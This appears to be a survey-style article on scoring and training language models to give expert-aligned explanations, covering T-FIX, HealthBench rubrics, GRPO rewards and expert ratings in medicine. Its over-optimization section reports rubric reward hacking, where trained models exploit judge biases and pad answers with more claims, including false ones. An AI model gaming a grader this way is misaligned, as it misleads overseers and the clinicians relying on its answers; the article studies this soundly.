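Deleting the last three claims shortens the explanation to "The patient has a temperature of 102°F and a heart rate of 118" and raises its score from 0.5 to (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

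Cutting the invented claim about distress improved the explanation, and cutting the claim about platelets did no harm. But the age claim was true, and a doctor would want to know that this patient is 71. Adding it back would lower the score from 1 to 0.83. Neither version mentions the lactate of 3.1, which meets a criterion by itself. This omission doesn't lower either score, because the score is the share of an explanation's claims that match the criteria, not how much of the relevant evidence the explanation covers.

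This choice is defensible because, as the earlier version of the paper points out, a high-quality explanation usually refers to only three to five criteria, so marking it down for every unused criterion would be wrong. The paper instead measures how evenly a model uses the whole list across all the cases in a task. This can reveal that a model cites fever for every patient, but not that it left out lactate for a particular patient.

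A completeness score would need to count only the criteria that apply to the case. This looks feasible for sepsis, because most of the criteria are numerical thresholds that ordinary code could check against the record. It would be much harder for surgery, where someone first has to identify the anatomy in the image.

The omission problem probably had little effect on the benchmark results, because the standard prompts asked for three to five sentences and nothing rewarded the models for a high T-FIX score. The problem would matter more if a developer trained a model to raise the score.

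### Do people agree with the scores?

Six PhD students in machine learning, trained by the domain experts, checked the pipeline's work on 35 explanations, five per task, with two students on each. The explanations contained 295 claims, 211 of which the paper counts as aligned. In the results by task, which appear in the earlier version of the paper, the students accepted 90% to 100% of the splits into claims, 83% to 93% of the filtering decisions and 89% to 98% of the alignment labels.

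Agreement between the students was less impressive. Havaldar and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.35 for sepsis to 0.66 for politeness. The paper calls this moderate to substantial agreement overall, but 0.35 is usually considered only fair.

High approval and low kappa can occur together. Suppose two students each approve 90% of the judge model's decisions. They would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 88% of the time, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Both students think the judge is usually right, but they often disagree about which decisions are mistakes. It's hard to tell from five sepsis explanations whether the judge or the students were at fault.

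It is also unclear which pipeline the students checked. The numbers of explanations and claims are the same in the earlier version, where the judge model rated each claim separately from 0 to 1. If this is the same study, it may not have tested the current grouping step.

The domain experts gave their views in interviews, after going through 10 to 20 examples for each task. They largely agreed with the judge model's labels, more so in physics and psychology than in medicine. Their objections were specific:

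- The cosmologists thought that a claim linking red clustering on a map to dense structures was a complete match, where the judge had labelled it partial.
- The psychologists found the judge too generous with "we". It gave full credit for solidarity when the word referred to an institution.
- The cardiac experts found labels that were right for the wrong reasons, and one case in which a 30-year-old counted as being of "advanced age".
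- The sepsis experts complained that explanations confused risk factors with diagnostic criteria, though the list they had approved begins with a risk factor, age.

These comments are useful for fixing the judge's instructions but weaker as validation. If the experts saw the judge's labels before forming their own view, the labels could have anchored them in the same way as the drafted criteria. The interviews were also qualitative, so they don't measure how closely the score follows an expert's own rating of a whole explanation.

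Scores also depend on the judge model. The earlier version compared three judges on three tasks. For the maps of matter, all three ranked the same model first and the same model second. For surgery, GPT-4o gave the four models average scores between 0.21 and 0.37, an open model from the Qwen family gave them 0.15 to 0.23, and Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled every claim irrelevant and gave all four models 0. The paper described the pipeline as robust to the choice of judge, which is hard to accept when one of the three judges failed completely on a task. The latest version still finds that scores shift with the judge, so T-FIX scores can only be safely compared if they came from the same judge.

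### What the models scored

Havaldar and colleagues tested six leading models of January 2026, all of which have since been superseded. Their average scores in the paper's results table were:

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cosmology and psychology (four tasks) | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The surgery scores in this table are higher than those in the paper's summary sentence. They are also higher than the 0.21 to 0.39 that older models scored in the earlier version, but the pipeline changed between versions, so the newer models may account for only part of the increase.

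Models may explain medicine worst, but we can't tell from the table because each task has its own criteria. The politeness list contains broad entries, such as whether a sentence addresses the reader directly, that almost any comment on the wording will match, while the sepsis list requires thresholds. Jin and colleagues warned against comparing FIX scores between tasks for much the same reason.

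One of the older results shows why alignment did not track accuracy. GPT-4o had to sort 100 astronomical objects into 14 classes based on how their brightness changed over time. It got between 9% and 13% right, where guessing would get about 7%. Yet its explanations averaged about 0.7 for alignment, its best scores on any of the seven tasks. The pipeline checks whether claims fit the input and support the model's answer, but not whether that answer is correct. A model can therefore get full credit for correctly describing a sharp peak and a slow decline, a feature that astrophysicists care about, and still choose the wrong class.

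Some of the answer keys would also obscure any relationship. The cardiac task counts a case as positive if at least three of four vital signs, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, left their normal range within two minutes. That is a sign of serious deterioration, but it is not cardiac arrest, which is what the model has to predict and what the experts' criteria describe. A model could therefore reason about arrest exactly as a cardiologist would and be marked wrong. The sepsis key instead overlaps with the experts' criteria. It counts a blood culture or at least two hours of antibiotics as evidence of infection, and one of the nine criteria is an early order for either, so an explanation that cites the order is partly repeating how the key defines sepsis.

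### Would it help to put the criteria in the prompt?

Havaldar and colleagues tried four prompting strategies: asking the model for an answer with a short explanation, asking it to reason step by step, having it question its own reasoning, and having it break the task into smaller questions. In the earlier version's results, the more elaborate strategies did not consistently improve scores. For example, switching from the plain prompt to self-questioning raised GPT-4o's score on surgery from 0.24 to 0.30 but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the maps of matter from 0.45 to 0.22.

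These results leave open whether prompting can produce expert-aligned explanations, because all four strategies give a model instructions on how to reason but not on what experts in the field look for. The prompts printed in the appendix don't contain the criteria for any of the seven tasks. The sepsis prompt describes the format of the record and includes an instruction to give a label and an explanation, but it doesn't mention lactate, shock index or any threshold. The cardiac prompt comes a little closer by including the fact that clinicians look for irregularities in the heart's electrical signal. The surgery prompt adds ten worked examples, each with a sample explanation, but there is no version without them for comparison.

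The experiment measured how often models use experts' criteria without being told what they are. This matters because most users won't supply a list. A developer who has the list would start by pasting it into the prompt, and the earlier version of the paper suggests prompting for a broader range of expert reasoning as future work.

There is some evidence from a related task that this helps. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) puts criteria directly into the prompts of models answering open-ended health questions, and reports better responses without further training. The responses were graded with separate rubrics that physicians had written for each question, so the models weren't simply repeating the grading criteria. However, the criteria in the prompts were condensed from such rubrics, which makes the test somewhat less independent. Answering a patient's question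 is different from explaining a prediction, so the result doesn't prove that the same approach would work in T-FIX, but it makes it likely that a prompt with the nine sepsis criteria would score higher than any of the four prompts tested there.

### One list per task, or one per case

Unlike T-FIX, HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for conversations about health, uses a separate rubric for every conversation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), which includes HealthBench in a larger suite of medical tests, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote these rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria in total. A judge model then checks each response against the rubric for its conversation.

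A physician writing a rubric for a single case can tailor the criteria to that case. For the invented sepsis patient, the rubric might have three criteria: the explanation cites the signs of inflammation, notes that the patient is over 65, and mentions the lactate of 3.1. If partial matches still earn half credit and the score is the average over these three criteria, the five-claim explanation scores (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5, the same as in T-FIX. The shortened explanation, which gets a perfect score in T-FIX, scores 0.33.

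The methods differ because T-FIX averages over the claims a model writes, while a case rubric averages over what the physician asked for. Leaving out the lactate therefore doesn't lower a T-FIX score, but omitting something the physician asked for does lower a rubric score, and completeness is one of the things HealthBench measures. Rubrics are weaker at penalizing padding. Twenty irrelevant sentences would lower the T-FIX average, but they wouldn't change the rubric score unless the physician had added a criterion against them.

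The T-FIX criteria also apply more widely than HealthBench's rubrics. Physicians wrote each HealthBench rubric for a single case, so a new patient would need a new one, while the T-FIX criteria apply to any new explanation for the same task with no further work from the experts. Yang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how specific the criteria are and how much work they take to produce. General principles, such as being helpful, honest and harmless, take little work but are too coarse to detect a misread lab result. Rubrics for single cases are the most specific and take the most work, and criteria for a whole field fall in between.

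The researchers derived a set of reusable criteria from HealthBench, where many of the original criteria overlap. For example, one prohibits inventing a lab result and another requires preserving the details of a patient's history, but both are about staying faithful to the evidence. The researchers took the criteria for tasks involving health data, where leading models did worst, and used software to cluster those with similar meanings. Domain experts reviewed and corrected the clusters, which left 29 criteria. Two experts then checked 500 of the assignments, about a tenth of the total, and judged 95% of them correct, with a kappa of 0.9. That is far above the agreement on T-FIX's labels, though sorting criteria by theme is probably easier than judging an explanation.

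Collecting principles this way makes anchoring less of a concern, because physicians wrote the source material case by case, without a common draft in front of them. HealthBench's designers had taken a similar approach. *Medmarks* describes a subset of 3,671 examples that uses just 34 criteria, fixed in advance and validated by several physicians. These criteria cover critical behaviour, such as telling someone to seek emergency care.

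But condensing the criteria loses detail. "Stay faithful to the evidence" is good advice for every patient but doesn't mention lactate. Yang and colleagues restore some of the context by having a language model rate how relevant each of the 29 criteria is to the question and keep only the most relevant. Its choices matched the human rubrics 83% of the time. The remaining 17% matter because a criterion the selector overlooks can't affect the score. If a selector missed the lactate criterion in a list like the one for sepsis, the two-claim explanation would lose no points for omitting lactate, just as it loses none under T-FIX.

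## How does reinforcement learning train a model to explain by those principles?

A rubric that scores finished explanations can also supply the reward for training a model to write better ones.

### One training step

Take the invented 71-year-old patient again, and suppose the physician's three criteria for the case now have weights: 2 for citing at least two signs of inflammation, 1 for mentioning the raised lactate and 1 for noting that the patient is over 65. The model writes four explanations, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A judge model then checks each one against the criteria. The reward for an explanation $\hat{y}$ of a case $x$ is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

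$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the explanation meets it and 0 if not.

| Explanation | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The patient looks very unwell." | None | 0 | −1.41 |
| B. "Temperature 102°F, heart rate 118." | Inflammation | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0 |
| C. "Aged 71, with a raised lactate of 3.1." | Lactate, age | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0 |
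| D. All four findings | All three | 4/4 = 1 | 1.41 |

The last column is what GRPO uses. It compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean of the four rewards is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.354, so A gets (0 − 0.5)/0.354, or about −1.41. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the words of D more likely and the words of A less likely. It doesn't push the words of B and C in either direction. Every word in an explanation gets the same advantage, so if D had also claimed that the patient looked distressed, this step would have made that claim more likely too.

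*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which estimates the expected reward by averaging the rewards for a group of answers to the same question. This uses fewer computing resources than training a second model to make the estimate.

If all the explanations in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case. This happens often with pass-or-fail rewards. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate that if each of eight outputs has a 10% chance of passing, the model will learn nothing from 43% of groups. They trained a model to rewrite search queries, using a reward that combined search results with a rubric based on experts' comments on about 100 rewrites. This reward varied within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward.

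Dividing by the standard deviation means that rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52 would produce the same advantages as those in the table. A trivial difference in reward, perhaps caused by the judge model's inconsistency, can therefore affect training as much as the difference between a useless explanation and a perfect one.

### The penalty for drifting

Over thousands of steps, these updates could turn the model's explanations into odd text that happens to score well. GRPO has two safeguards. It removes the incentive to change a word's probability by more than about 20% in a single update, and it can subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

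$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ (the KL divergence) measures how much the two models' probability distributions over possible texts differ. The developer chooses $\beta$, which Bansal and colleagues set to 0.1.

Suppose the starting model opens 5% of its explanations with "The patient meets the SIRS criteria", and training raises this to 50% without changing anything else. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95), or about 0.83, so the penalty is 0.083. If the model opened every explanation this way, the penalty would be 0.30.

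The penalty discourages the model from using one formula for every patient, but it measures only how much the model changes. It therefore penalizes a change that makes explanations more accurate as much as an equally large change that makes them worse. Some developers leave the penalty out, as *AgentMath* (2025) does to let the model explore more freely.

### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Writing so many rubrics by hand would have been very expensive, so they had a language model, GPT-4o or o3-mini, read a reference answer to each question and write a list of criteria. Each list had 7.5 criteria on average, and the model labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Expert knowledge came from the reference answers, though stronger language models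 had written some of those.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give over the first four hours to a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq but recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall.

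The researchers tried two ways of combining the criteria:

- Explicit: the judge model checks each criterion separately, and the weighted formula above gives the reward. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9.
- Implicit: the judge model reads the whole list and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10.

The explicit method is easier to inspect, but its weights can produce strange results. A response that met every criterion except the recommended dose would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, even though the question was about the dose.

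Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared the result with the model before training, its standard instruction-tuned version, and models trained with three other rewards: a rating with no rubric, a rating based on comparison with the reference answer, and a rating that used the same four generic criteria, such as being concise, for every question.

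The implicit method did best overall. In relative terms, it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than the rating with no rubric, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It scored only slightly higher than the rating based on the reference answer. The generic rubric did worse than the rubrics written for each question, which suggests that a model learns more from specific principles than from general ones such as "be accurate and concise."

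A second experiment used HealthBench questions for training, so the researchers could compare model-written rubrics with physicians' own. They tested each model on 1,000 other HealthBench questions:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Rating with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
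| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did about as well as rubrics a model derived from good answers. If this holds up, experts who have already written or approved good answers may not also need to write criteria. The paper says that even the weakest rubric method significantly outperformed rating against a reference answer, but their results, 32.0% and 31.7%, are practically the same.

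The details of the rubrics mattered little. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were poor, because writing good ones means anticipating the mistakes a model will make.

Rubrics also helped judges of every size tested, especially the small ones, choose between a physician-approved answer and a deliberately worsened version. When four different judges supplied the training reward, the resulting models scored 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics and 22.0% to 25.4% without. The model trained with the smallest judge improved most, from 22.0% to 26.7%, but with the next smallest judge the difference was only 0.1 points. So a rubric can partly make up for a weak judge, but not reliably.

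GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the main HealthBench results, so the trained models may have learned to produce answers it scores highly as well as better medicine. That can't explain the gain on multiple-choice questions, which have a known answer. The study trained models to answer questions, and explanations were only part of what it rewarded. Havaldar and colleagues leave training models for expert alignment to future work.

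### Rewarding similarity to a tutor's explanation

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, do without a rubric. They trained a model on questions from the Italian medical-school entrance exam, each of which came with a tutor's step-by-step explanation. A small text encoder, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) that represents its meaning, processes the model's explanation and the tutor's. The reward depends on the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Explanations all resemble one another to some extent, so the researchers subtract the similarity to an average explanation and multiply the result by four:

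$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\,\big[\cos(v_{\text{model}}, v_{\text{tutor}}) - \cos(v_{\text{model}}, v_{\text{average}})\big]$$

An explanation with a similarity of 0.85 to the tutor's and 0.65 to the average would get 0.8. The model also gets one point for a correct answer, one for the right format, and a reward for including some reasoning before the answer.

Three language models compared the resulting explanations with those of models trained in other ways. Training with the similarity reward led to an Elo rating of 1554, on the scale used for chess players, compared with 1507 for training on word overlap with the tutor's text and 1481 for training on a judge model's scores. The lead of about 73 points over training on a judge model's scores means winning about 60% of comparisons. No tutors or students rated the explanations, and accuracy on a set of reasoning questions was about 58% with all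 three rewards.

The encoder takes much less compute to run than a judge model. But this method needs a tutor's text for every training question, and it can't identify what is wrong with an explanation. One that gave the patient's lactate as 1.3 instead of 3.1 would probably still be very similar to the reference, whereas a judge model with a rubric could catch the error. The method could also penalize a sound explanation whose reasoning differs from the tutor's. Similarity may be good enough for teaching, where overall structure matters a lot, but a rubric looks safer for sepsis, where the argument depends mostly on a few numbers.

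### Over-optimization

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random error. Early in training, a model can raise its score by writing better text. Once it has made the easy improvements, it may raise its score more easily by exploiting the judge's biases. The score then keeps rising while an expert's opinion of the text would fall. Researchers call this over-optimization, and *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 demonstration by Gao and colleagues, who used reward models instead of rubrics.

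Studies of over-optimization usually use stronger language models in place of experts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

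Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes, one of which is mistakes by the judge. Among criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, they measured how often three stronger models all disagreed. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving full credit when only part of a criterion was met. For example, a judge might accept a fever alone when the criterion requires two signs of inflammation.

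The other cause is the rubric. Even after the model was trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of medical questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when not using it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence that the rubrics caused this is correlational, but the explanation is plausible, because it is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. Software generated these rubrics, but the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench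 have a similar bias, with 76.1% of the weight rewarding the presence of something. Today's judge models are much better than GPT-4o-mini and should make fewer mistakes, but even a perfect judge would reward padding if the rubric did.

One remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a question, so that no single trick raises the score every time. In the later part of training, the stronger judge gave science answers an average score of 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it, and medical answers 30.1% with it and 28.2% without. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. It barely changed the peak, so a developer who knew when to stop training could do about as well without it.

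### Stopping to ask the expert again

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use expert feedback to update the judge during training. In one version, they train a model against a cheap judge for 50 steps at a time, then have an expert grade 100 outputs. If the expert's scores have fallen noticeably, they stop, collect new written feedback and use it to rewrite the judge's rubric before continuing. In another version, they use the expert's feedback to fine-tune the judge itself. They do this at fixed intervals, because a fine-tuned judge is harder to exploit.

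The "expert" was a stronger language model, and neither task involved explaining a prediction. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement they got by using the expert's own scores as the reward throughout, which took on the order of 100,000 expert samples:

| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
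|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric rewritten from feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the rubric is the approach closest to what a hospital might do with its list of sepsis criteria, but the results were disappointing. Most of the gain came early, and on research plans it did no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Fine-tuning worked much better, but even its lightest version started with 3,000 expert samples. A physician spending five minutes on each would need 250 hours.

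The expert's written comments helped the judge more than the scores did. When the judge learned only from the scores, over-optimization began within 200 steps of each update. A judge that learned only from the comments did as well as one that had both. Learning from comments would suit physicians, who may find it easier to say what is wrong with an explanation than to score it out of 100. It is unclear whether their comments would be as consistent as a language model's.

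### What the reward has to settle

A developer training the sepsis model would have to decide how much to reward a correct prediction relative to a good explanation. If each can add up to 1 point, a wrong prediction with a perfect explanation gets the same reward as a correct prediction with an explanation that scores 0.

Adjusting the reward weights may not be enough. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The models learned to stay within the limit in about 100 steps, but their accuracy dropped at first. Halving the weight of the length reward made little difference. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. Combined with the paper's variant of GRPO, which standardizes each reward separately before adding them, this change raised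 one model's accuracy on a hard maths competition from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

The same rule for sepsis would reward a good explanation only when the prediction was right. The model would no longer be rewarded for well-argued mistakes, but it would also not be trained to explain its wrong predictions clearly, and those are the ones a doctor most needs to recognise as wrong. Another option is to have the model write the explanation first and base its answer on it, as in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026). Rewarding correct decisions then also favours explanations that lead to them.

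Length also needs some control, because a rubric that mostly rewards additions encourages padding. A model trained on the T-FIX score alone might instead learn to make one safe claim and stop. Multiplying the two scores could help. The two-claim explanation that cites only the temperature and heart rate gets 1 from T-FIX but 0.33 from the unweighted case rubric, for a product of 0.33. An explanation that adds the patient's age and lactate, with their thresholds, would get 1 from both. This is only arithmetic on an invented case, and a model in training might well learn to exploit the combined score.

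A model can most easily exploit a criterion that only requires it to name something, such as the inflammatory criteria. "Names at least two abnormal signs and gives their values" is harder to satisfy with a stock phrase. A negative criterion could remove credit for saying that a patient meets the inflammatory criteria when they don't. The negative criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards*, called pitfalls, made no difference, but physicians who know which mistakes are common might write better ones.

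None of these criteria tests faithfulness, so some researchers reward it directly. Others reward explanations for the decisions their readers make.

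## Do experts rate the trained explanations more highly?

In four studies from 2026, experts compared explanations without knowing which model had written them, and mostly preferred those from a specially trained model. Two of the studies used reinforcement learning to reward explanations for meeting criteria. The other two rewarded correct answers, and experts liked those models' explanations too. So high ratings alone don't show that training a model on experts' principles helps.

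### What the training rewarded

In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to answer psychiatry questions and explain their answers. Five psychiatrists wrote the rubric. An explanation earns 2 points for each of five kinds of clinical content it gets right (causes, symptoms, examination findings, alternative diagnoses and treatment), and it gains or loses 1 point for clarity and 1 for organization. During training, a judge model used this rubric to give each explanation a reward from −2 to 12. The judge had learned from 18,569 examples that GPT-5 generated from psychiatry papers. Five experts checked a tenth of these examples and found 83% acceptable.

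*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) based its criteria on what later happened to each patient. The researchers cut records of hospital stays at random points. A language model that could see the whole record wrote a question about the next step in care, such as whether a patient's kidney function called for a different dose of an antibiotic. It then wrote a reference answer and a rubric based on what the hospital staff did next. The model in training saw only the record up to the cut, and the rubric determined its reward.

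To set a standard for care, Nagar and colleagues left out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, but a good outcome doesn't prove that every step of the care was right. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the criteria considered 89% of them relevant.

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) took their principles from clinical guidelines. They used language models to convert recommendations from 841 US guideline documents into 2,793 short programs. Each program takes facts about a patient, such as age and kidney function, and returns the recommended action. Running the programs on invented patients produced questions with known answers. A language model put each program's steps into words, and the MedGuideX model learned to imitate this reasoning, including how a recommendation changes when one fact about the patient changes. The reinforcement learning that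 followed rewarded only the final answer and the format, not the quality of the explanation, so the guidelines influenced the explanations through the examples.

Experts' principles played almost no part in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*. The model first imitated GPT-5's explanations of mortgage decisions. It then received a reward whenever its decision to approve or deny a loan matched the lender's.

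| Study | Reward | Compared with | Raters | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Psychiatrists' rubric | Same model before training | 3 clinicians, 521 pairs | Clarity improved in 64% of pairs, clinical content in 49% |
| Nagar and colleagues | Rubrics based on later care | GPT-5 and two smaller models | 2 surgeons and 2 family doctors, about 1,000 verdicts | Surgeons preferred it to GPT-5 86% of the time, family doctors 48% |
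| Shen and colleagues | Correct answers | GPT-5.0 | 2 physicians, 30 cases | Preferred in 93 of 160 judgements, with 28 for GPT-5.0 and 39 ties |
| *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* | Correct decisions | Same model before training | 3 loan professionals, 30 reviews | Preferred in 24 of 30 |

### Better answers make explanations look better

One case that Shen and colleagues print in full describes a 42-year-old woman with blurred vision in one eye. MedGuideX correctly diagnosed central serous chorioretinopathy, a build-up of fluid under the retina. But its explanation mentioned mild inflammation in the front chamber of the eye, where there was none according to the record. The few inflammatory cells were in the vitreous, the gel behind the lens. GPT-5.0 located the cells correctly but got the diagnosis wrong. A rater who knew the correct diagnosis could easily prefer MedGuideX's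 explanation and overlook its mistake.

This problem affects the mortgage study most. Training raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 85%, and the experts' review was not limited to cases that both versions had decided correctly. In the paper's example, the untrained model approved a $205,000 refinancing for someone earning $42,000 a year, while the trained model refused it, as the real lender had. A loan officer would probably choose the trained model's explanation, however well the untrained model's was written.

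The experts rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on three questions:

- Does it fit the proposed decision and the file? The average rose from 2.2 to 3.9.
- Does it convey why the model reached the decision? The average rose from 2.4 to 3.6.
- Does it focus on the risks that matter? The average rose from 3.4 to 4.4.

The largest increase was on the question most closely tied to the decision. (The p-values in the paper are too high for 30 ratings of each version, so the tests may have used fewer.)

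A rough estimate suggests that the trained model's higher accuracy explains some, but not all, of the experts' preference for its explanations. If the experts always chose the explanation with the correct decision when only one was correct, and otherwise chose at random, they would choose the trained model about 61% of the time (0.5 + (0.845 − 0.627)/2), or in 18 of 30 reviews. They actually chose it in 24. The estimate uses the two versions' accuracy on the full test set, which may differ from their accuracy on these 30 reviews. Imitating GPT-5's explanations could account for some of the remaining preference.

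Lin and colleagues avoid this problem to some extent by reporting the clinicians' ratings separately according to whether each answer was right. The average changes after training were:

| Answer before and after training | Clinical content (0 to 10) | Clarity (−1 to 1) | Organization (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +2.18 | +0.85 | +0.99 |
| Wrong both times | +0.42 | +0.91 | +0.24 |
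| Right, then wrong | −1.88 | +0.38 | +0.25 |

Ratings for clinical content depended mostly on whether the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong both before and after training, content ratings still rose, but only about a fifth as much as when training corrected the answer. Clarity ratings rose in every group, and by about as much when the answer stayed wrong as when training corrected it.

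The bottom row is a little worrying because it shows cases where the trained model explained a wrong answer more clearly than the original model had explained the right one. The clinicians had the correct answer in front of them and marked the content down, but a doctor without it might not have noticed the error.

Wrong answers were common in this study because Lin and colleagues tested the models on questions that at least five of 13 language models had answered incorrectly. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 28% to 32%, so it was still wrong about two-thirds of the time.

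### Comparing only correct answers

Shen and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly. Their two physicians compared MedGuideX with GPT-5.0 only on cases where both models had reached the correct diagnosis. Each physician judged 20 cases, ten of which they shared, so there were 40 judgements on each question:

| Which response is better? | MedGuideX | GPT-5.0 | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks to the evidence in the record | 17 | 3 | 20 |
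| Valid clinical reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Complete reasoning | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clear and concise | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The paper calls the first quality faithfulness, meaning agreement with the patient's record rather than with whatever produced the model's answer. Half of the judgements on this quality were ties, and the paper reports that MedGuideX won 85% of the rest.

Even so, this is the best evidence in the four studies that experts can prefer one model's reasoning when its answers are no better. The result for completeness is far too lopsided to be chance, the result for validity is fairly convincing, and clarity was a draw.

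The restriction may not have excluded every wrong diagnosis. A language model decided which diagnoses counted as correct, and it accepted close paraphrases. The questionnaire's sample page shows a patient whose correct diagnosis was hyperlipemic abdominal crisis, a condition that mimics pancreatitis. One of the two responses gave pancreatitis as the diagnosis. If this was one of the 30 cases, at least one comparison included a wrong answer.

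Restricting the cases also makes the ratings less informative about ordinary use. A doctor using either model would read its explanations of wrong answers as well as right ones, and the physicians rated only explanations of right answers. On the full set of 897 cases, GPT-5.0 was right 55% of the time and MedGuideX 41%. The physicians might have preferred MedGuideX's reasoning on wrong answers too, but more complete and better-argued reasoning isn't much of an advantage when the diagnosis is wrong.

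### More complete, or just longer?

MedGuideX did best on completeness, which is also the quality most likely to come from writing more. In the eye case, MedGuideX's explanation was eight sentences long and GPT-5.0's was three. A longer explanation can include more of the evidence, so the physicians' ratings may reflect the difference in length.

Length is a bigger problem in *CLR-voyance*. The trained model's responses averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5's. When a judge model applied the rubrics, CLR-voyance scored 81% for completeness and GPT-5 scored 60%, but GPT-5 was slightly ahead on communication quality, 94% to 90%. Physicians then compared whole responses, including the reasoning and the final answer, and made one overall choice rather than rating each quality separately.

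The two orthopaedic surgeons strongly preferred CLR-voyance to GPT-5, while the two family doctors were evenly split. Nagar and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether these results include comparisons on which the two doctors in a group disagreed. The gap between the specialties was wider among comparisons where both doctors agreed. The surgeons chose CLR-voyance in all 24 of these, and the family doctors chose it in 10 of 27.

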